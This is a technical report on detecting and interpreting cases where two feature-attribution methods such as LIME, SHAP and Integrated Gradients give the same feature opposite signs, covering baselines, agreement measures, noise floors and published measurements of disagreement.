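# When two feature-attribution methods give the same feature opposite signs: detecting, explaining and acting on the conflict

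## What an attribution says about a single prediction

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. Each method takes the model and a single case, such as a loan application, and returns a number for each piece of information about that case. Readers take a positive number to mean that the information counted towards the prediction, and a negative number to mean that it counted against it. The size of the number represents how much the information counted. For the same prediction, two methods can give the same piece of information different numbers, even with opposite signs.

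*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from an interview with a data scientist, in which a model had denied someone a loan. One explanation put a bankruptcy among the top features and gave it a positive contribution to the denial, while another gave it a negative contribution. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Lenders expect a bankruptcy to count towards denial, so a model that counts it in the applicant's favour looks faulty. The conflict also affects what the applicant should do next. Waiting for the bankruptcy to drop off the credit record may help if it pushed towards denial, but looks useless if it pushed the other way, in which case the applicant should work on something else. Two methods are in a sign conflict when both place a feature among the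 most important for a case and give it opposite signs.

### Model, instance, sign and baseline

A model here is a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers, the features, into one number. For the lender, that number might be the probability of denial. The instance $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the case whose prediction needs explaining. An attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one entry per feature. Each entry has a sign and a magnitude, which is its absolute value.

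An attribution's sign has meaning only relative to a particular output. If a model gives denial a probability of 0.8 and approval 0.2, whatever raises one lowers the other, so an attribution for approval has the opposite signs to one for denial. Sign conventions also differ, and *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), an early paper on gradient explanations, uses two. In its general definition, a positive entry means that raising the feature lowers the probability of the class the model chose. For models with two classes, it uses the gradient of the positive class's probability, so a positive entry means that raising the feature raises that probability.

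Most methods also need a baseline, the input (or distribution of inputs) with which they compare the instance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A model has no built-in representation of absence, so someone has to choose one. For images, the paper suggests a black image. For tabular data, common choices are a row of zeros, the average case or a sample of real cases.

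The choice of baseline can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the instance (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (defined below) gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature differs from its baseline value.

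### Five methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature rises slightly from its present value and the others stay where they are:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A positive gradient means a slightly higher value of the feature would give a higher output. The gradient needs no baseline and is quick to compute, because the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. Some versions report only the gradient's absolute value, which discards the sign, so their results cannot conflict in sign with another method's.

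Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A positive number means that moving the feature slightly towards zero would lower the output. The idea comes from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what that term added to the score. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (2021) describes the gradient as a measure of the output's sensitivity to a feature, and the gradient times the feature's value as a measure of the feature's contribution. This product implicitly uses zero as its baseline, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) makes explicit. A feature whose value is zero therefore always gets an attribution of zero. For example, an applicant with no bankruptcies would get an attribution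 of zero for that feature, however much the model rewards a clean record.

Both methods look only at the immediate surroundings of the instance, and that can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the instance:

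$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A positive attribution means that, along the line from baseline to instance, the change in this feature raised the output on balance. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by the feature's total change. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is 1.

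LIME treats the model as a black box and uses no gradients. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method first rewrites the instance as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies with some components switched off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a linear model $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$ to the outputs:

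$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for a copy, $z$ is the same copy in the form the model accepts, $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of components small. The attributions are the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$. A positive coefficient means that, among the weighted copies, the output tends to be higher when the component is present. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache have positive coefficients, and the absence of fatigue has a negative one.

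SHAP starts from a question in game theory: how should players who earned a sum together divide it? The players are the features, and the sum is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answer with the Shapley value. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the output to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Then

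$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A positive SHAP value means learning this feature's value raises the expected output on average, across all the orders in which the features could become known. The bracket is the change in expected output when we add feature $i$ to the features in $S$, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order.

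The formula leaves open what to do about the unknown features, and the two usual answers give two versions of SHAP:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Marginal SHAP, which Sarpong and Commey call interventional, fills in the unknown features $\bar S$ from other cases without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values consistent with the known ones. Suppose a model uses only income, and home value closely tracks income. Marginal SHAP gives home value zero because changing it never changes the output, while conditional SHAP gives it some of the credit because it carries information about income. The two versions agree when features are independent, but real features seldom are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independence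 to make the computation feasible. Kernel SHAP, their estimator for arbitrary models, therefore computes marginal values by default. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, has options for both. So the name "SHAP" alone doesn't identify which version a report uses.

### Completeness

An attribution has completeness if its entries add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

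In both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline prediction, which for SHAP is the average prediction. Integrated Gradients has this property because adding up the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in the prediction, apart from a small error from using finitely many points. SHAP has it by construction, and Kernel SHAP imposes it as a constraint even when it only samples the possible sets of features.

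The other three methods do not satisfy it in general. Gradient times input always does when the model is linear. LIME's attributions can fail to add up to the total because its line is fitted to the weighted copies as a whole and need not pass through the instance itself. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights, with no penalty, makes LIME's regression compute Shapley values. LIME's own weights are different and were chosen heuristically.

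The product model gives a numerical example of the differences. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the instance (1, 1), so a complete attribution has to sum to 1. The LIME row uses no penalty and weights of 1 for the instance, 1/2 for each copy with one feature switched off, and 1/4 for the copy with both off.

| Method | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
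| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the instance (1, 3), its output rises by 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole increase to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley value credits half to each feature. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one somewhat subjective.

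### Why people compare signs and not magnitudes

Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the probability of denial for every thousand dollars of debt. The applicant owes 30 thousand dollars and the average applicant owes 18 thousand. The gradient is 0.01 per thousand dollars. A LIME coefficient is the same kind of quantity. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, read it as the change in the outcome for a change of one unit in the feature, with the other features unchanged. (With present-or-absent components, one unit is the step from absent to present.)

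For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP value as its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Here that is 0.01 × (30 − 18) = 0.12, so the feature accounts for twelve percentage points of the gap between this prediction and the average one.

The slope of 0.01 and the SHAP value of 0.12 aren't directly comparable, because the slope is a change in the model's output per thousand dollars of debt and the SHAP value is an amount of output. If the lender records debt in dollars instead of thousands, the slope shrinks to 0.00001 and the SHAP value stays at 0.12. Methods that report in the same unit can still give attributions of different sizes, because they measure from different starting points. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero both give this applicant's debt 0.30, while SHAP gives it 0.12.

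An attribution's sign, like its magnitude, depends on the quantity the method measures, so two methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. Every number in the example is positive, but for an applicant with below-average debt, a positive slope and a negative SHAP value are both correct. Signs look comparable across methods because they have no unit, and practitioners treat them that way. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 considered the raw values of different methods not directly comparable, yet 19 counted a mismatch of signs among the top features as a disagreement.

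### Method, run and model

Two attributions for the same person can differ because they come from different methods, different runs of the same method, or different trained models. In this report, a sign conflict can arise only from a difference in method, with the model and the instance held fixed. Differences between runs or models are easy to mistake for one.

Several methods give different results on repeated runs because they rely on random sampling. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and most SHAP estimators randomly draw the cases that fill in for unknown features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on one neural network and one denied loan from a German credit dataset. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest,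 although the model and its confident prediction had not changed. Plain gradients and TreeSHAP with a fixed set of background cases don't have this randomness. But when one LIME run disagrees with one SHAP run, the cause may be only the random variation between repeated runs of either method.

An attribution explains one model's prediction, so two models that make the same prediction can have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP attributions from models of similar accuracy on 24 datasets, using only cases where all the models made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a linear one.

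Signs can also flip between models. Salih and colleagues applied LIME to four models that predict heart attacks from UK Biobank data. For the same person, alcohol consumption pointed towards a heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, but away from it in the decision tree and the boosted trees. These opposite signs are not evidence of a conflict between methods, because LIME produced all of them.

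## How to detect a sign conflict on one instance

To find a sign conflict, an analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output of the same model, in terms of the same features. The analyst then compares the signs the methods give to the features they both rank near the top. If a sign differs, the analyst reruns both methods to see whether the difference is larger than their random variation.

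### Ruling out false alarms

The first check is whether both programs explain the same class. The probabilities of denial and approval add up to 1, so attributions for the two have opposite signs. If one program explains denial and the other explains approval, every feature seems to be in conflict even though the methods agree. A quick test is to reverse every sign in one list and compare again. If all the conflicts disappear, the programs probably explained different classes, which you can confirm in their settings.

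This test doesn't work with more than two classes. Class probabilities still add up to 1, so a feature's attributions add up to zero across the classes, and a feature that raises the probability of one class must lower that of at least one other. But it may leave others unchanged, so an explanation of one class doesn't determine the explanation of another. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, therefore draws a separate view for each class in a three-class weather problem but only one view for a two-class credit problem.

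Reading signs from the numbers is safer than reading them from a plot, because color conventions differ. A user study by Krishna and colleagues used red bars for negative attributions and blue bars for positive ones, while many SHAP plots use red for positive attributions.

The next check is whether both methods explain the output on the same scale. Some programs explain the probability $p$ and others the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a gradient has the same sign on both scales. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different signs on the two scales because they combine changes at several inputs, and each scale weights those changes differently. For example, a change from 0.95 to 0.99 is small as a probability but large in log-odds.

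Suppose a model has two features that interact, and SHAP uses a single baseline. The table shows the effect of moving feature 1 from its baseline value to its actual value.

| Feature 2 | Log-odds | Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its baseline value | 3 to 6 | +3 | +0.045 |
| At its actual value | 1 to −1 | −2 | −0.462 |
| Average (SHAP value of feature 1) | | +0.5 | −0.21 |

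Both SHAP values are exact and describe the same model and person. An analyst who compared SHAP in log-odds with another method in probabilities could mistake this reversal for a conflict between methods. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, avoided this problem by using Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the same output, the probability that a person earns more than $50,000.

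The two methods must also use the same features. Many models can't take a category such as occupation as input directly, so software replaces it with one column of zeros and ones per occupation (one-hot encoding). In Patel's model, 12 features became 106 columns. An explainer applied to those columns would have given occupation 15 separate attributions. Suppose the column for a person's own occupation gets −0.02 and the other 14 columns get +0.05 in total. A method that treats occupation as one feature might well give it a positive number, which would look like a conflict with the −0.02. Patel gave both explainers the 12 original features and left the encoding inside the model. Hwang and colleagues did the same in their SHAP experiments. They add that an explainer working on separate columns can create impossible people, such as someone with several occupations at once.

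By default, LIME's software for tables sorts each continuous feature into quartiles and reports a coefficient for belonging to the instance's quartile, which changes what the sign means. A positive coefficient for age then means that being in this age band goes with a higher output than being in the others. Without binning, it means that the output rises with age. For a 25-year-old whose youth lowers their predicted income, the binned coefficient is negative and the unbinned one is positive. Comparing either with SHAP may be legitimate, but the analyst has to know which one the software produced.

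Reversing how a feature is coded has a similar effect. If a lender switches from recording bankruptcy as 1 to recording a clean history as 1, the gradient changes sign. The SHAP value stays the same because it measures the effect of the applicant's actual record, however that record is coded.

Sarpong and Commey would rule out more cases than this. They first require that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare the baselines and how each method fills in missing features, and then measure each method's approximation error. They would report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. By that standard, a gradient and a SHAP value can hardly ever disagree, because they compute different quantities. This rule suits someone checking whether a method is faulty, but a loan officer with two contradictory explanations still has to decide what to tell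 the applicant, and a difference in baselines explains the contradiction without removing it. For detection, then, mismatches of class, scale or encoding invalidate the comparison, while differences in baseline are recorded with the conflict.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned what data scientists had told them in interviews into six measures. Four of them look only at the top-k features, the $k$ features with the largest attributions in absolute value. For an explanation $E$, write $T_k(E)$ for that set, $R_E(i)$ for the rank of feature $i$ and $S_E(i)$ for its sign. Let $T = T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)$ be the features that explanations $A$ and $B$ both place in their top $k$. Then

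$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T : R_A(i) = R_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T : S_A(i) = S_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T : S_A(i) = S_B(i),\ R_A(i) = R_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more disagreement. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, so a feature that comes first in one list and second in the other lowers the score as much as a feature missing from one list.

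The other two measures use a set $F$ of $n$ features that the user cares about, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings. Without ties it equals

$$\text{rank correlation} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i \in F} \big(R_A(i) - R_B(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

and runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order. It answers questions such as whether salary matters more than credit score, which 16 of the 25 interviewees said they ask.

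Only sign agreement and signed rank agreement take signs into account by definition. Rank correlation may or may not, because Krishna and colleagues specify that the top-k features are chosen by absolute value but don't say whether the ranks also use absolute values. Using signed instead of absolute values can change the result completely, as the example below shows.

### Telling a reversed sign from a missing feature

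Sign agreement can be low even when the two methods give no feature opposite signs. A feature lowers it if both methods rank it highly but give it opposite signs, or if only one method ranks it highly, even when the signs match.

Take three explanations of the same prediction, with five features each:

- A = (0.42, −0.31, 0.12, −0.05, 0.02)
- B = (−0.38, −0.29, 0.03, 0.15, −0.01)
- C = (0.40, −0.03, 0.02, −0.20, 0.15)

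With $k = 3$, the top features are 1, 2 and 3 for A; 1, 2 and 4 for B; and 1, 4 and 5 for C. A and B share features 1 and 2. Both give feature 2 a negative attribution, but A gives feature 1 a large positive attribution and B gives it a large negative one. A and C share only feature 1, and both give it a positive attribution.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
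| Rank agreement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation, by absolute value | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, by absolute value | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature agreement minus sign agreement | 1/3 | 0 |

Sign agreement is 1/3 for both pairs, although only A and B have a sign conflict. Rank correlation is misleading here because it is higher for A and B, which give the most important feature opposite signs. Their correlation is 0.9 because their rankings by absolute value differ only in the order of features 3 and 4. Ranking by signed value instead, from most positive to most negative, lowers it to −0.3.

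The last row isolates the conflict. Feature agreement counts the features that both methods put in the top $k$, and sign agreement counts those that also have the same sign. What remains is the conflict share, the fraction of the top $k$ that both methods include but give opposite signs:

$$\text{conflict share} = \frac{|\{i \in T : A_i B_i < 0\}|}{k}$$

The subtraction gives exactly this number as long as no shared feature has an attribution of zero. Zero has no sign, so a feature with 0 in one list and 0.1 in the other isn't in conflict, but it still lowers sign agreement. Zeros can enter the top $k$ when a method assigns zero to most features. Patel notes that Kernel SHAP can do this under its default settings, because the software selects a subset of features and sets the others to exactly zero. The formula for the conflict share excludes zeros.

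Feature agreement and sign agreement have the same denominator, so you can also subtract one from the other using published averages. For LIME and Kernel SHAP on images, Krishna and colleagues report feature agreement of 0.954 and sign agreement of 0.922, so signs differed for about 3% of the top-k places.

A conflict share by itself can mislead. A and B have a conflict share of 1/3, but they share only two features, so they contradict each other on half of what they have in common. The number also depends on $k$:

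| $k$ | Features in both top-k lists | Features in conflict | Conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 3/5 |

At $k = 5$ the comparison includes every feature, even feature 5, whose attributions of 0.02 and −0.01 may be meaningless. The analyst should therefore choose $k$ before looking at the results, to match the number of features the explanation's readers will see. Krishna and colleagues' interviewees typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. That is too many for models with few features, since the top 5 of 7 features is nearly all of them.

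Reversing all of B's signs makes A and B agree on feature 1 but conflict on feature 2, which leaves the conflict share at 1/3. So a mix-up of classes can't explain this conflict.

### Comparing the conflict with the noise floor

With LIME and most versions of SHAP, an attribution near zero can be positive in one run and negative in the next. The noise floor is how much an attribution varies when the same method explains the same instance repeatedly. Opposite signs count as a conflict only if both attributions are further from zero than their noise floors.

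Jansen, Geleijnse and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability in Breast Cancer Survival*, tested whether LIME gives a feature the same sign each time it is run on the same patient. They trained a boosted-tree model with six features on Netherlands Cancer Registry records to predict whether patients would be alive ten years after surgery. The data covered 46,284 patients, a fifth of whom were in the test set. They ran LIME 100 times for each test patient and counted a feature as consistent only if it had the same sign in all 100 runs.

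| Feature | Patients with the same LIME sign in all 100 runs | Patients for whom LIME and SHAP agree on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Age | over 98% | 97.5% |
| Tumour stage | over 98% | 99.6% |
| Tumour grade | over 98% | 99.9% |
| Share of removed lymph nodes with cancer | 74% | 95.9% |
| Tumour size | 55% | 91.9% |
| Number of lymph nodes removed | 8% | 87.8% |

The 8% is less alarming than it looks, because one stray run can make a feature fail the test, and every extra run makes that more likely. Suppose a feature's attribution is normally distributed across runs, with a mean two standard deviations from zero. A single run then gives the wrong sign 2.3% of the time. The chance that all runs give the same sign is 89% for five runs but 10% for 100. It is better to report the share of runs that give the more common sign, since its expected value hardly depends on the number of runs.

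The three features with the least stable LIME signs are also the three on which LIME and SHAP agree least. Jansen and colleagues compared the two methods across the whole test set, including patients whose LIME signs were unstable. For the number of lymph nodes removed, the two methods gave opposite signs in 12.2% of patients, and LIME's sampling alone may explain some of these conflicts. That feature also had the smallest overall importance under SHAP, so many of the conflicts might not have appeared in a short top-k list.

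The evidence on rerunning SHAP concerns ranks more than signs. Hwang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times per instance, each time with a new sample of 100 cases to fill in for unknown features. They used four datasets about income, credit and diabetes, and compared the differences between runs with reference levels from random models of disagreement. Measured by the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of attributions, practically no pair of runs exceeded the reference. But for a neural network, the top three features changed by more than the reference in 24% to 49% of comparisons between runs, depending on the dataset. On the largest credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time.

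The study didn't count sign changes, but its results still matter for detection because a sign conflict requires both methods to rank the feature in the top $k$. If $k = 3$ and a feature drops out of one method's top three in half of its runs, the conflict will appear and disappear even though neither sign changes. One run of each method can therefore miss a conflict or produce a spurious one. With $m$ runs of each method, the analyst can check all $m^2$ pairings and record the fraction in which the feature is in conflict.

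Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to choose $k$ based on how much attributions vary between reruns. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets and estimated the spread of each feature's attribution. An explanation is k-stable if the spreads of its top $k$ features overlap so little that their order is reliable. With a random forest, SHAP was stable up to at least as large a $k$ as LIME for every instance in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of instances in the other two. In the first two, SHAP's large samples made its results almost identical from run to run. The method tests whether features' attributions can be distinguished from each other, but an analyst checking for a sign conflict also needs to know whether each attribution can be distinguished from zero.

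### Setting a threshold

Patel's experiment from November 2026 shows how much a noise floor can change a conclusion. Patel trained a random forest on US census data, then kept it fixed to test whether rounding a feature changes its attribution. In six versions of the experiment, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a broad band. In one version, everyone from 44 to 90 counted as 67. Each time, Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people with three runs of Kernel SHAP and five of LIME. Patel measured the noise floor by comparing runs on the original ages with each other.

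Simply rerunning Kernel SHAP moved the attribution of age by a median of 0.0003, and rerunning LIME moved it by 0.0022. The two methods report in different units, so Patel also divided each attribution by the total absolute attribution in its list:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j} |\phi_j|}$$

On this scale LIME was still about five times noisier than SHAP. Rounding age changed the SHAP attribution by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across the six versions, while LIME's change exceeded its noise floor in only two. Without this comparison to the noise floor, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of rounding.

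The result for LIME depends on the scale, because after normalisation only one of the six versions clearly exceeded the floor. A threshold therefore has to be reported with its scale. Patel also warns that normalised attributions are comparable in size but still don't measure the same thing. The experiment covered one feature, one dataset and one model, so its numbers shouldn't be used as noise floors elsewhere.

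Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the differences between reruns. The same idea works for signs. For each method and feature, the noise floor is the 95th percentile of the absolute differences between pairs of repeated, normalised runs. A conflict passes if, under both methods, the feature's average attribution is further from zero than the floor. If the noise is normally distributed, the floor is about 2.8 standard deviations, and an attribution that far from zero has the wrong sign in about 3 runs out of 1,000. The noise may not be normally distributed, so the signs are worth checking directly too, for example by requiring the same sign in at least 95% of runs.

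Suppose the floors in the example are 0.03 for A and 0.06 for B, and treat the lists as averages over the runs. The absolute attributions add up to 0.92 in A and 0.86 in B, which gives these normalised values for the features with opposite signs:

| Feature | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.46 | −0.44 | Above both floors |
| 4 | −0.05 | +0.17 | Above both floors, but outside A's top 3 |
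| 5 | +0.02 | −0.01 | Below both floors |

With $k = 3$, feature 1 remains in conflict. With $k = 5$, the conflict share falls from 3/5 to 2/5, because feature 5's opposite signs can't be distinguished from noise.

Three runs give only three pairs, too few to estimate a 95th percentile for a single instance. Patel could pool pairs from 120 people. For one instance, 20 runs give 190 pairs, although these overlap and carry less information than 190 independent differences would. One Kernel SHAP explanation took Patel about 2.5 seconds, so 20 would take less than a minute. Repeating the runs for every case in a large dataset takes much longer. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan applicants once.

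Methods without random sampling have a noise floor of zero, as Thackshanaramana confirmed for TreeSHAP by running it ten times on the same input. Any nonzero attribution then passes the test, however small, so the threshold also needs a minimum size, such as 5% of the total absolute attribution. Setting that minimum is a judgement about what matters to the reader, because rerunning the method can't determine it.

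An attribution can be inaccurate even when its noise floor is low or zero. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with 100 representative ones from a clustering algorithm. The results hardly varied between runs, but they often differed from those with the full training data. For the largest credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline also returns the same numbers every time, even when they contain error from using too few points along the path.

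The analyst has to use more computation to catch errors of this kind. Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the attributions and their ranks stopped changing much, which took 2,000 samples for their tabular data. If a sign flips when the number of samples doubles, the original number was too low to establish that the methods conflict.

The quality scores that often come with explanations can't replace these checks. In Patel's experiment, Kernel SHAP's attributions added up to the right total almost perfectly, but the method guarantees that, so it isn't evidence of stability. LIME's score measures how well its linear model fits the perturbed copies, and the median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version of the experiment, including the one where the attribution of age changed most.

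### What to record

If a flag contains only "LIME and SHAP disagree", the next reader can't tell whether the disagreement is real or repeat the check. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the model, output, features, baseline and random seeds. A flag for a sign conflict needs these details for both methods, along with the results of the comparison. The right-hand column below fills in the example, assuming 20 runs per method in which the sign of feature 1 never changed.

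| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and instance | Model version, case identifier, prediction |
| Output | Class, and whether probability or log-odds |
| Features | Encoding, grouping, and whether LIME used bins |
| Settings of each method | Version, baseline, treatment of missing features, number of samples, seeds |
| Comparison | $k = 3$, ranked by absolute value |
| Agreement | Feature agreement 2/3, sign agreement 1/3, conflict share 1/3 |
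| Feature in conflict | Feature 1 and its value in this case |
| Normalised attributions | +0.46 (rank 1) and −0.44 (rank 1) |
| Sign across reruns | Positive in 20 of 20 runs, negative in 20 of 20 runs |
| Noise floors | 0.03 and 0.06, as 95th percentiles on the normalised scale |
| Result | Conflict above the noise floor |

The check needs a third result, between "conflict" and "no conflict", for opposite signs that fall below the noise floor. In that case, at least one method's sign for the feature is unreliable, so the methods haven't been shown to agree. Anyone who later sees a single run of that method should know that another run could have given the opposite sign.

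## How often methods conflict

Attribution methods often disagree, but it is much less clear how often they give an important feature opposite signs. Most published figures are either counts of people who have encountered a disagreement or measures of how differently two methods rank the features. A few can be used to calculate how often signs are reversed, and those rates range from 0.1% to about 12%, depending on the feature and the data.

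### What data scientists report

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 (84%) said they regularly encounter disagreements between explanations. These could include differences in the top features or their order as well as opposite signs, so the 84% is not specific to sign conflicts.

The 84% is also a share of people, each of whom makes many comparisons. Even if only one prediction in a hundred produced a disagreement, someone who compared two methods on 182 predictions would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one.

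A later online survey, which also had 25 participants, including 12 from the interviews, gave a similar result. Of the 19 who answered a question about their daily work, 14 (74%) said they see disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention. Krishna and colleagues recruited by emailing explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so the participants probably knew more about the problem than most users of these tools.

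Survey participants also compared pairs of explanations, and in 68% of responses they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with strong disagreement, so this figure doesn't measure how often methods conflict in general.

### Measurements on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement directly. The final version of their study, published in 2024, covers six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the instance.

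| Data | Model | Instances explained | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network | 1,198 | 7 |
| German Credit | The same four types | 200 | 20 |
| AG News | A neural network for text | 7,600 | Words, about 44 per text |
| PASCAL VOC images | An image classifier, ResNet-18 | 1,449 | Segments or pixels |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models in the study use features such as age and number of prior crimes to predict whether the COMPAS score is high or low. Tree models have no usable gradients, so the study compares only LIME and Kernel SHAP for them.

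On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Both results held regardless of the model, the measure or the number of top features. The gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed consistently with the other two methods. Similarly, every survey participant who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad found at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients found some disagreement.

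For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. But two unrelated rankings of seven features have a negative correlation almost half the time, and among 1,198 defendants, even methods that usually agree can easily have a few negative values.

Chance matters for the other measures too. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven COMPAS features, and two such lists always share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6. Two unrelated explanations, with random rankings and random signs, would on average score as follows:

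| Measure | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 | News, top 11 of about 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The study treats a score below 0.75 on any of these as a non-trivial disagreement. On COMPAS, unrelated explanations nearly reach that threshold for feature agreement. Two explanations that differ only in the order of their top two features score 0.6 on rank agreement, which is below the threshold. A measure that gives partial credit for close ranks showed more agreement on the same data.

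Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its larger number of features leaves more room for explanations to differ. Some of the difference is expected by chance, because random rankings of all the features would have an average rank agreement of 1/7 on COMPAS and 1/20 on German Credit. When they added a dataset with 128 features, disagreement didn't change drastically overall, although LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods.

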